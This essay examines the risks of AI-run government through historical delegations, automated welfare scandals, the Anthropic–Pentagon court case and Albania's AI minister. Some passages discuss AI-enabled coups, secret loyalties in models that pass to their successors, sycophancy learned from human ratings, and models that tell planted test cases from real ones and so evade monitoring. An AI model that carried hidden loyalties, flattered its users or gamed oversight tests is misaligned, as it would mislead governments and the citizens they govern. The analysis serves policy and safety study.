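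If AI systems loyal only to the ruler replaced soldiers and police, the ruler's allies could no longer threaten a coup. A new dictator could then be as secure on the first day as Stalin was after years of purges. Alternatively, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rivals could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them, and give those systems the military power to do so. Both arrangements would prevent coups, but only the enforced compromise would leave anyone able to restrain the ruler.

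AI might also strengthen rebels. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that AGI could give states unprecedented means of control, but also that its rapid spread to private groups could leave states unable to govern. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids this problem by assuming that the dominant institution has far more loyal AI systems than anyone else. A government that bought the same models as its citizens could not count on that advantage.

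### When soldiers and officials refused

Some of these causes of collapse also ended bad governments. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The authorities had assembled thousands of armed police and soldiers, but local commanders let the march pass. A month later, after a muddled announcement about new travel rules, crowds gathered at the Berlin Wall. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing, could get no useful instructions from his superiors and opened the gate.

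In Romania that December, Nicolae Ceauşescu ordered his forces to disperse protesters. Svolik recounts that the army refused to keep using force once the protests had spread across the country, and that Ceauşescu was under arrest within three days. Over a thousand people still died in the revolution, most of them after he had fled.

Disloyal insiders started the Moscow coup of August 1991, and other insiders stopped it by disobeying them. The head of the KGB, the defence minister and other senior officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and declared a state of emergency. They planned to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused. The coup collapsed on its third day.

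A single refusal matters only if the ruler cannot easily find someone else to carry out the order. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The authorities imprisoned him, and other officers carried out the orders.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who seizes power has always needed the cooperation of many others, and that AI could replace those people. They describe three dangers. A head of state could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could give systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to the models they help to build. A small group could also have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or cyberattack. They note that successful coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions,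 so a plotter would not have to control the whole army.

Replacing human officers with copies of one AI model could make a coup easier to carry out. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs 50 officers, each with a 90% chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 cooperate is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If 50 copies of one AI model hold these posts and receive the same instructions, they may all give the same answer, so the chance could be close to 90%. Real officers do not decide independently either, since they watch one another and try to join the winning side. Even so, a plotter has to win over many people, and any of them may reveal the plot.

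An AI state could therefore be much harder to overthrow but also easier to capture. Fewer people could betray it, but each of them, such as an engineer with access to a model's training, would have more power. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outside experts check it for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control a country's military AI. These measures would help only if they were in place before a plotter gained control.

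They would also not reproduce everything that human refusal did. A system that followed the law strictly might have been on the wrong side in both 1989 and 1991. The Leipzig march had no permit, so dispersing it would probably have been legal in East Germany. The plotters in Moscow claimed that Gorbachev was ill and that the vice-president was lawfully taking over. Officers held back partly out of conscience, partly because they doubted the official story, and partly because they feared what would happen to them if the order failed. A government could train an AI to weigh such things, but that AI might then also disobey a lawful elected government. Human states have always accepted some of this risk, and as a result ministers and palace guards have sometimes taken power for themselves.

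### New ways for an AI government to fail

An AI government would also face dangers that earlier regimes did not, such as those that come from replacing its models. Old software becomes insecure and falls behind, so a government that kept its first model would grow weaker than its rivals. Each replacement is a kind of succession, because the new model may interpret the same instructions differently. The Soviet Union changed leader only about half a dozen times in seven decades, while a government that replaced its model every two years would do so 35 times. If each replacement had a 99% chance of preserving the values that mattered, the chance that all 35 did so would be about 70%.

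A government could handle this succession better than a royal one. It could run the old and new models on the same cases, compare their decisions, and bring back the old model if the new one did badly. But tests can miss rare situations, and a model that helped to train its successor could influence the result. Replacement also allows correction, since voters could demand a different model as they now demand a different minister.

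In practice, the supplier may decide when a government's AI is replaced. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it to paying users within days after complaints. A ministry that rented its AI might have no more say than those users did. A government that depended on one company could also lose its administration through a bankruptcy, a contract dispute or another country's sanctions. In 2025, after the United States had imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped its services to the court, which later decided to move to open-source office software. Owning the model and the computers would reduce this dependence, but few countries could afford to build a leading model.

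Faster change is a further danger. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could speed up both invention and the social processes behind wars and shifts of power, so that people would live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year. If everything that ends constitutions happened 20 times as fast, half of all constitutions would be gone in about eleven months. Elkins and colleagues argue that the flexibility a constitution needs depends on how quickly the world changes. Norway's parliament can adopt a constitutional amendment only after an election has followed the proposal, which would be far too slow in such a world. A government there would have to let AI amend its rules before most citizens had understood the problem, or slow the changes down. Finnveden and colleagues expect that people in power would choose more stability, if only to protect themselves during their own lifetimes.

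### Why Venice lasted

The Republic of Venice is a useful test of whether institutions last by resisting change or by adapting. It had an elected head of state, the doge, from the eighth century until 1797. For most of that time, its leading families agreed that no doge should become a hereditary prince. From 1268, they chose each one through a series of nine committees, some drawn by lot and others elected, which made the result very hard to rig. When Doge Marino Falier plotted to seize full power in 1355, the republic beheaded him. After a doge died, officials examined his conduct and could tighten the oath his successor had to swear. The electors usually chose old men, who were unlikely to rule for long.

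Venice kept this aim by changing many other things. It set up the Council of Ten as a temporary body after a failed revolt in 1310, and later made it permanent. In 1381, after almost losing a war against Genoa, it admitted thirty families to the nobility for their help in the war. It conquered territory on the Italian mainland in the fifteenth century, and sold noble rank in the seventeenth to pay for a war against the Ottomans.

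But Venice's nobles would not adapt in ways that threatened their hold on power. From 1297, they began to restrict membership of the Great Council, the state's central assembly, to established families. Diego Puga and Daniel Trefler argued in 2014 that trade had made new merchants rich enough to challenge the old elite, which responded by shutting them out of politics and then out of the most profitable trade. The closure seems to have made the regime more secure for centuries while making the economy less open. It would count as a success in a study of stability, even though it harmed the merchants it excluded.

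The lagoon also protected Venice from armies, so its constitution was not the only reason the republic lasted. By the eighteenth century, the nobility was shrinking and many of its members were poor, but the government arrested the reformers Angelo Querini in 1761 and Giorgio Pisani in 1780. The republic was still safe from a coup by its doge, the danger its founders had feared most. In May 1797, with Napoleon's army at the edge of the lagoon, the Great Council voted to abolish the republic, although too few members were present for a valid vote.

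## What happened to rulers who handed power to agents

Kings had reason to fear the people who ran their armies, correspondence and treasuries, just as Venice's nobles feared that their head of state would make himself king. An AI that governed on somebody's behalf would hold a similar position, so the history of ministers, guards and secretaries is probably the closest available evidence of how such arrangements end.

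A servant who controls what a ruler knows can hold power without taking the throne. Suppose 100 petitions reach a palace every day and the king has time for ten. The king decides those ten freely, but the secretary who picked them has settled what happens to the other 90. To find out what he was missing, the king would have to read the petitions he has no time for. The secretary would gain little by taking the throne and could lose a lot. People obey the king partly because they believe he has a right to rule, and nobody believes that of the secretary. Shoguns governed Japan for most of the period from 1192 to 1868 while emperors stayed on the throne, so an institution can last for centuries after its head has stopped governing.

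### Three Chinese intermediaries

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that AI could do to modern governments what powerful ministers did to Chinese emperors. Officials could keep the formal right to decide while the practical capacity to govern moved to whatever system filters their records and drafts their decisions. This can happen without anyone intending it if the verification gap is wide enough that officials approve decisions they cannot check. Niu illustrates the argument with episodes from the Qin, Tang and Ming dynasties.

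In 207 BC the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and told the emperor that it was a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him. Some kept silent, some agreed with Zhao Gao, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had the honest ones prosecuted, and after that, according to the historian Sima Qian, all the officials were terrified of him. They had learned that they could be punished for honesty, so the emperor could no longer rely on what they told him.

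Niu compares Zhao Gao's punishment of honesty to a common method of training AI models, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to flatter. The comparison is loose, because Zhao Gao punished honesty for his own ends, whereas a model learns flattery from the people it flatters.

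A king who promotes whoever agrees with him would be a closer parallel. The difference affects the remedy because a company can change how it rates answers, but the emperor could not change what Zhao Gao wanted. Sima Qian wrote about a century later, under the dynasty that replaced the Qin, so the story may have been embellished.

Under the Tang, palace eunuchs came to control how documents reached the emperor. After the An Lushan rebellion of 755–763, emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they used eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others, which let them influence decisions without forging anything. If news of a famine arrived after the emperor had approved a campaign, it had no effect on the decision. Niu compares this with retrieval, the step in which an AI system searches a database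 and passes only the closest matches to the model that writes the answer. The official who reads the answer cannot see what the search left out.

This account understates the importance of the eunuchs' soldiers. As Michael Dalby describes in *The Cambridge History of China* (1979), eunuchs also commanded the main army around the capital. When Emperor Wenzong's allies tried to massacre the eunuchs in 835, eunuch-led troops killed over a thousand people, and Wenzong never regained control. Handling documents gave the eunuchs influence, but the army probably made that influence hard to take away.

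In 1380 the Ming dynasty's Hongwu Emperor, who suspected his chief minister of treason, abolished the post and took on its work himself. By a much-quoted count, more than 3,000 matters reached him in eight days in 1384, or about 400 a day. If he worked for twelve hours and gave each matter ten minutes, he could deal with 72 a day, fewer than one in five. Later emperors relied on grand secretaries, who attached a slip with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve the reply in red ink in a moment, but he had to study the case to write a different one. Niu sees the same imbalance in effort when a language model drafts a decision for an official to sign.

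Ray Huang's *1587, a Year of No Significance* (1981) suggests that an emperor could still do his secretaries a good deal of harm but had little other power. Zhang Juzheng ran the empire for the young Wanli Emperor from 1572 until Zhang died in 1582. Wanli then disgraced him posthumously and confiscated his family's property. Yet when Wanli wanted to make a younger son his heir, his officials resisted for about fifteen years, and he gave way in 1601. He protested by leaving posts unfilled and documents unanswered. An official who can only refuse what an AI has drafted might likewise be able to obstruct the government but not run it.

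The next dynasty, the Qing, found a partial remedy. Silas Wu's *Communication and Imperial Control in China* (1970) traces how, from the 1690s, its emperors had certain officials send them secret letters, which they could compare with the regular reports. By the 1730s a new inner body, the Grand Council, was helping the emperor handle the letters, so this second channel also had an intermediary.

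### A clean record with two explanations

Niu also looks for the verification gap in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. If digital administration keeps mistakes from becoming public, a country that puts more services online should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu took the failures from the AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports and other public accounts, and measured digital administration with the United Nations' Online Service Index, which runs from 0 to 1. The test compares each country with itself over time and allows for a general trend.

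When the index rose by 0.1, the chance that the database recorded any incident in that country the following year was about ten percentage points lower. The estimate is imprecise (a coefficient of −1.004 with a standard error of 0.498) and significant only at the lenient 10% level. A second model could include only the six countries that had some years with incidents and some without. In that model, the same rise was associated with nearly 50% lower odds of a recorded incident, a result significant at the usual 5% level. Six countries are very few for such a test, and the United Nations publishes the index only every other year.

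Niu found no link between the index and the number of incidents per person (−0.018, standard error 0.124), and concluded that digital administration makes failures less visible without making them smaller once they surface. But that regression covers all 80 observations, including years with no incidents, so it does not isolate the size of the failures that surfaced.

Even a much larger study of this kind would face a problem that Niu discusses. An administration that prevents errors, or quietly corrects them, leaves the same record as one that hides them. Suppose one country has 100 failures a year and the public hears of 10% of them, while another has 20 and the public hears of 50%. Both have ten recorded failures. Niu points to scandals over automated welfare decisions in Australia and the Netherlands, highly digitised states where harm built up for years before it became a political crisis.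 Those cases show that a lack of reported failures can be misleading, but not how often it is, because nobody holds an inquiry into a system that worked. To tell whether an administration had few errors or hid them, outsiders would have to re-examine a random sample of its decisions, including ones that nobody had complained about.

### Servants who took over

Armed servants have gone further than secretaries and taken the throne. Rulers across the medieval Islamic world bought boys, many of them Turks from the steppe, and trained them as cavalry. These *mamluks* had no local relatives or land, so they seemed safer than nobles. Robert Irwin's *The Middle East in the Middle Ages* (1986) describes how they came to rule Egypt. In 1239 most of the followers of al-Salih Ayyub, a prince of Egypt's ruling family, deserted him, but his mamluks stayed. He became sultan the next year and bought many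 more. He died in 1249, during a French crusade against Egypt, and his mamluks helped defeat the invaders. His son Turanshah then began giving the best posts to his own followers, and in May 1250 the mamluks killed him. Within months one of them, Aybak, was sultan, with a child of the old dynasty as nominal co-ruler. Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517.

Al-Salih was right that his soldiers would be loyal to him, the man who had bought and trained them, but they did not extend that loyalty to his heir.

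The Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' standing infantry, began similarly, as boys taken from Christian families. They never put one of their own on the throne, but they made it dangerous for a sultan to replace them. They overthrew and killed Osman II in 1622 after hearing that he planned a new army, and in 1807 they joined a revolt that deposed Selim III, who had created one. Mahmud II finally destroyed the corps in 1826, two centuries after Osman's death, having spent years building up loyal artillery and winning over the clergy. Baki Tezcan argues in *The Second Ottoman Empire* (2010) that the Janissaries also protected their many allies among townspeople from arbitrary rule, somewhat as parliaments did elsewhere.

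The Frankish mayors of the palace began as managers of the royal household. They controlled access to the king, and in time they also controlled his lands and appointments. In the 650s the mayor Grimoald seems to have put his own son on the throne, and rivals soon had Grimoald killed. Later mayors waited longer to claim the throne. Charles Martel ruled without any king from 737 until his death in 741, but his sons faced revolts and found it useful to install one, Childeric III, in 743. In 751 Charles's son Pippin, with the pope's approval, had himself made king and sent Childeric to a monastery.

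The best-known picture of the last Merovingian kings comes from a biographer of Pippin's son Charlemagne, who described them as long-haired figureheads travelling by ox-cart. Ian Wood's *The Merovingian Kingdoms* (1994) treats this picture as largely propaganda. Childebert III, who died in 711, still gave judgments in court against his own mayor's sons, so the kings lost most of their power within about two generations, faster than the legend suggests.

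In a larger comparison from 2013, Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney found that Christian kings and Muslim rulers held power for similar lengths of time in the eighth century, but that Christian kings later lasted longer. They argue that this was because European kings depended for soldiers on local lords, who could bargain with them, while sultans who bought mamluks didn't need to bargain with anyone. The two regions also differed in many other ways, including their rules of succession, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But it counts against the idea that a ruler becomes safer by replacing people who can refuse with servants who depend on the ruler for everything.

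### Delegations that mostly held

Since the late 1980s, dozens of governments have let their central banks set interest rates without asking ministers. A government that faces an election is tempted to cut rates for a quick boom, even though inflation will follow later. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. They found that countries with more independent central banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

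Critics doubt that central bank independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued that countries with a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation tend to get both low inflation and an independent bank. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained almost none of the difference in inflation between countries after accounting for other influences. In 2008 Daron Acemoglu and colleagues reported that reforms helped mostly where politicians faced moderate constraints, because politicians with few constraints could ignore the new law and those with many had less bad policy to correct.

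No central bank has used its independence to take over a government. The limits on the Bank of England are fairly typical. The Treasury sets its target, a separate office measures inflation, and the governor must explain any large miss in a public letter. The Treasury can also take back control of interest rates in extreme circumstances. Even so, central banks have gained power within their mandates. The assets of America's Federal Reserve grew from under $1 trillion in 2007 to almost $9 trillion in 2022, mostly because it bought government and mortgage bonds to support the economy. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should delegate only where they can state a clear goal, and should keep large choices about who gains and loses for themselves.

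Constitutional courts have a much vaguer task than central banks, and they can overrule the parliaments that created them. Judges on Germany's court serve one term of up to twelve years, and parliament chooses their successors by a two-thirds majority. The court has no soldiers, so its rulings take effect only because others obey them. Constitutional courts have lost power to governments more often than they have taken it from them. In Hungary, for example, the government elected in 2010 limited the constitutional court's jurisdiction and added judges of its own choosing.

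India is an exception. Its Supreme Court, an unarmed agent, gained control over its own replacement just by interpreting the rules. In 1993 it ruled that senior judges should have the decisive say in choosing new ones. Parliament amended the constitution in 2014 to give the choice to a mixed commission, but the court struck the amendment down the next year. Defenders of the judges' control say that it keeps politicians from packing the courts, and they may be right.

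The early Roman Republic delegated more power than any of these, for less time. In an emergency, a consul could name a dictator, who had to step down when the task was done or after six months at the latest. Romans appointed dozens of dictators up to 202 BC, and according to tradition they all stepped down. Much of the evidence comes from Livy, who wrote centuries after the earliest cases and favored stories with a moral. The office then lapsed for 120 years. Sulla, at the head of a victorious army, revived it in 82 BC without a time limit. He resigned, but Julius Caesar, who followed his example in taking the office, became dictator for life in 44 BC.

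### What separates the two groups

A fixed term cannot be the whole explanation. According to the same Roman tradition, the city chose ten men in 451 BC to write its laws and suspended its other high offices while they worked. A second group of ten refused to step down when their year ended, and did so only after the army and the common people had walked out of the city. Machiavelli argued in his *Discourses* that dictators did no harm because the consuls, tribunes and Senate stayed in office and could watch them, while nobody was left to watch the ten. The story may be partly legend, but the argument is sound, because a time limit works only if somebody other than the officeholder can enforce it.

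A narrow mandate isn't enough either. The Janissaries' job was to fight, which is narrower than a constitutional court's. Narrowness seems to help mainly by making an agent easier to monitor. Anyone can compare a 2% target with a published inflation rate, but it is much harder to judge whether a grand vizier governed well. The monitor must also get its information from a source other than the agent. If the Bank of England measured inflation itself, its letters would be much less useful as a check.

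The power to recall an agent is the explanation that best fits these cases. Rulers can use that power when they have a replacement ready and don't need the agent's cooperation. Osman II had the legal right to dismiss the Janissaries, but he had no other troops to do it with. A government that dismisses a central banker only has to sign an order and appoint another economist. Recall can also be too easy, because a government that can remove its agent on a whim gets little benefit from delegating. Turkey's President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors in less than two years, the last in 2021. The bank then cut interest rates while prices were rising fast, and official inflation passed 85% in 2022.

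These cases are far from a random sample, because chroniclers wrote more about usurpers than about the thousands of ministers who served and retired. Most central banks have also been independent for only thirty or forty years, whereas the mayors of the palace had been in office for well over a century before one of them became king.

### How far an AI resembles a minister

An AI system has no children to put on a throne and no estates to enlarge, but this is only partly reassuring. Mamluks also had neither when they arrived, and they acquired shared interests later, while living in the barracks.

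Software differs from human officials in ways that can help a government supervise it. A government can store every document that an AI reads, run the same case through another system, and keep a replacement ready. It can also reverse Zhao Gao's test by mixing cases with known answers in with the real ones. If an AI mishandled 2% of one kind of case, 100 planted cases of that kind would expose at least one error about 87% of the time. No emperor could test a grand secretary this way. The method fails if the AI can tell planted cases from real ones, which recent models often can.

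Niu's proposals would use these advantages. A system would log each document it found but left out, and why. Officials would have to look at the evidence before approving an important decision, and each draft would come with a written case against it. The people who improve a system's scores would have no say in whether it was safe to release. If an office spent six minutes checking each of 1,000 decisions a day, it would need 100 hours of work a day, or about 13 full-time staff. One person could check a random 50 in five hours, which would probably catch common errors but miss rare ones.

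The largest difference between AI systems and human ministers is that AI systems can be retrained, but this is also the weakest point in the comparison. Emperors wanted to change their ministers' characters and could not. A government that rents its AI does not retrain the model itself. The company that trains the model decides what it will refuse, which sources it relies on and how it drafts, so the company may be the one acting as minister.

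### The Anthropic ruling

A dispute over this influence reached an American appeals court in 2026. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, let the Pentagon use the model but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded a contract that permitted all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and officials ordered its removal within 180 days. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised.

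Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". On this reasoning, a developer that cannot change an installed model still has power over the customer, because the customer will need the next version.

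The judges disagreed about whether motive mattered. The law covers attempts to "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, says the majority took "manipulate" to mean any skilful control, with good intentions or bad. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate and deceptive subversion, not "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

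The court deferred to the Pentagon on national security without finding that Anthropic would sabotage anything. A month earlier, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had set aside a parallel designation under a narrower law. ABC News reports that Lin concluded the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. The appeals ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree. But Henderson's objection concerns what the law covers, so even if the full court sided with her, developers would still have the influence that the majority described.

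Whether that influence is a danger depends on who is trying to restrain whom. To the Pentagon, Anthropic looks like a Janissary corps that has told the sultan which wars it will fight, but to a citizen who fears surveillance, its restrictions look more like the refusals of the officers in Leipzig and Moscow. The Pentagon could recall Claude because other companies sold comparable models, though it allowed itself six months to do so. Henderson pointed out that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation. If a government can always find a more obedient supplier, it keeps control of its AI but loses a check on itself.

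A state could avoid dependence on a company by training its own model. The Hongwu Emperor tried to end a similar dependence by abolishing the post of chief minister, but the work passed to secretaries. In a state laboratory, the engineers who chose the training data and the official who approved each new version would have much of the influence the company has now, and fewer outsiders could notice how they used it.

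## What has happened where governments handed decisions to software

Governments let software decide who owed them money years before language models were commercially available. Three of these programs did so much harm that courts, parliaments and official inquiries later reconstructed who had known what, and when. The programs were simple, and they are well documented only because they failed. They are therefore good evidence of how automated government handles mistakes, but not of how often it makes them.

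### Robodebt in Australia

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid. The tax office usually held only yearly totals, so the software divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

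Averaging annual income across fortnights works only for people with steady earnings. A student might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then claim benefits from January to June and truthfully report no income. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student would seem to have hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits. Staff had previously treated such a mismatch mainly as a reason to look into a case. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier, and if they couldn't, the government relied on the average.

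The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income did not fit the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an averaged income could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed against his rulings nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had no way to learn of them.

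Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid then took test cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, the government conceded one of them and stopped relying on averages. A royal commission called Robodebt "crude and cruel" in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and the parents pay the rest. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so parents who could not prove they had paid their full share lost the entire allowance. A family that received €10,000 and owed €1,000 itself, but had receipts for only €900, would have had to repay the full €10,000. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

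From 2013, a model trained on past files helped to choose whom to investigate. It gave applications a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority had already found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. But the software did only part of the damage, because people applied the all-or-nothing rule, which was older than the model.

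The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the strict reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. A lawyer inside the tax authority had written in 2017 that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not act on her memo. The national ombudsman criticised the authority the same year. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pressing the issue and finally forced a change. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later. By 2025 the government had recognised over 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000, a total of at least €1.2 billion.

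### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan introduced MiDAS, a program that searched unemployment claims for fraud. It compared the earnings claimants reported each week with those employers reported each quarter, and in many cases it spread the quarter's pay evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt later did with yearly income. When the figures differed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. It recorded fraud if the claimant did not answer within ten days.

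Fraud means deliberate deception, so finding it requires judging what someone intended. Michigan had replaced that discretion with a fixed rule that treated claimants who did not respond as guilty. The penalty was four times the overpayment, on top of repaying the overpayment itself. A claimant accused of taking US$2,000 too much owed US$10,000 before interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

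Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and Michigan stopped making fully automatic findings that summer. It later reviewed its old cases and reversed 85% of about 40,000 findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of about 22,600 that had involved staff. The staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped, but their involvement was clearly a poor safeguard. Michigan refunded about US$21 million. In 2022, after its supreme court had allowed victims to claim damages, the state agreed to pay another US$20 million.

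### Who corrected the programs

| Program | Time until the faulty practice stopped | Who forced the change | Who had failed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Over 4 years | Legal aid lawyers and the Federal Court | Government lawyers, the appeals tribunal |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Over 10 years for the all-or-nothing rule | Journalists and members of parliament | An internal lawyer and, for years, the highest court |
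| MiDAS | About 2 years | Claimants, a union and their lawyers | Staff who took part in the findings |

None of these programs could correct itself. Each did roughly what its makers had specified, so a technical check would have found no malfunction.

People corrected all three, but it took years, and a different institution succeeded each time. Courts ended Robodebt, but in the Dutch case others had to show the highest court its own mistake. A country that relied on only one of these institutions might have waited much longer. The political systems survived easily. The Dutch cabinet fell, but the prime minister's party came first again in the election two months later.

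The agencies got little warning from successful appeals, because most people don't appeal. In a hypothetical case, a program accuses 50,000 people of fraud and is wrong about 40,000 of them. If one in twenty of the wrongly accused appeals and wins, the agency loses 2,000 cases. An official who counted only those cases as errors would report an error rate of 4%, when the true rate was 80%.

### What carries over to present models

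A current language model would probably not repeat Robodebt's arithmetic. It could read payslips, ask the student when the job had ended and explain the answer plainly. It might also notice that thousands of replies contained the same complaint and report it.

But officials in Australia had been warned by legal advice in 2014, and officials in the Netherlands by a memo in 2017, and they carried on. Australia's budget already included more than A$1 billion in expected savings, which gave ministers a strong reason not to ask whether the debts were real. A better model would have produced better warnings, but the same people could still have ignored them. An AI that refused to issue unlawful demands would have been more useful, though a government that wanted the money could have asked its supplier for one that would issue them.

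These programs also applied one instruction to hundreds of thousands of people before any court had considered it, and citizens had to prove the software wrong. Both features have little to do with how sophisticated the software was. Language models would make both easier to arrange, since they could also handle cases that used to need a clerk.

The old programs were easier to correct in one respect. The fault in Robodebt was a rule, so Victoria Legal Aid could explain it to a judge in a few sentences. A language model that judged each claim on its merits might treat one group unfairly without following any rule that a lawyer could point to. To prove the unfairness, the lawyer would have to run the same case through the system many times with the details changed. Nobody can perform this test on a human official, and the results could be powerful evidence, but only if the government had to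 give opponents access to the system.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI a title. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence, with the job of overseeing public procurement (EUISS, 2025). He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). According to Firstpost, he said that the power to award contracts would move from the ministries to the AI step by step.

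A week later Diella appeared on screens in parliament as a woman in traditional dress. In a speech reported by DW, it said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the debate ended after 25 minutes.

Diella was hardly a minister in law. *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, by Kayser-Bril, quotes a decree of 19 September under which Prime Minister Rama himself "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry. Rama therefore holds the office, and he answers for Diella as he would for a department's computer system.

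There is also no public sign that Diella has awarded a contract. Koha's *Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption*, which retells a *New York Times* report from January 2026, says that Diella helps people apply for government services online but does not yet assess bids. Koha also mentions an analysis by the German Council on Foreign Relations that credited the AI ministry with more efficient and impartial decisions on tenders. It is hard to see which decisions these were if Diella was not yet assessing bids.

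In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, Brojka (2026) found in May that AKSHI was expected to buy a different AI system for procurement, and called the announcements about Diella close to public relations. Albania had already amended its procurement law in 2024 to let AI help draft requests for bids, suspend and restart tenders after complaints, and monitor whether suppliers keep to their contracts. But the amendments do not specify who monitors the AI or who is liable when it goes wrong. Brojka asked AKSHI about this and had received no answer when her paper came out.

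By then AKSHI was under investigation for corruption. Tirana Times (2025) reported that Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors obtained measures against eight people in December 2025, and that the agency's director and deputy director were placed under house arrest. Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest* reported that prosecutors suspected AKSHI of fixing 12 tenders in advance. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) describes allegations that cash was hidden in wine boxes and that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 to make him withdraw appeals against AKSHI's tenders. Authorities had ordered the seizure of over €40 million in assets. In late August police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors accuse of being a central figure in the scheme, Tirana Times (2026) reported.

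These are accusations, and by mid-August the prosecutors had not indicted anyone. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The investigation was still open when Diella completed its first year in September, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

Even if every accusation proved false, the case would expose a gap in Rama's original argument. Although software can't take bribes, the people who build it, supply its data and maintain it can. Kayser-Bril points out that somebody could favour a bidder by altering the code or the training data, which might leave less trace than a meeting between a minister and a contractor. An AI could also favour the wrong firms without anyone intending it. Brojka warns that if it learned from past tenders, and some of those were corrupt, it would keep favouring the firms that had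 won them.

Albania has had more success against corruption with an institution staffed by people. Its special prosecution unit, founded in 2019, has arrested a former president, the mayor of Tirana and a deputy prime minister, and Koha quotes a European Union report that praised the unit's results. The unit also investigated the makers of the AI minister.

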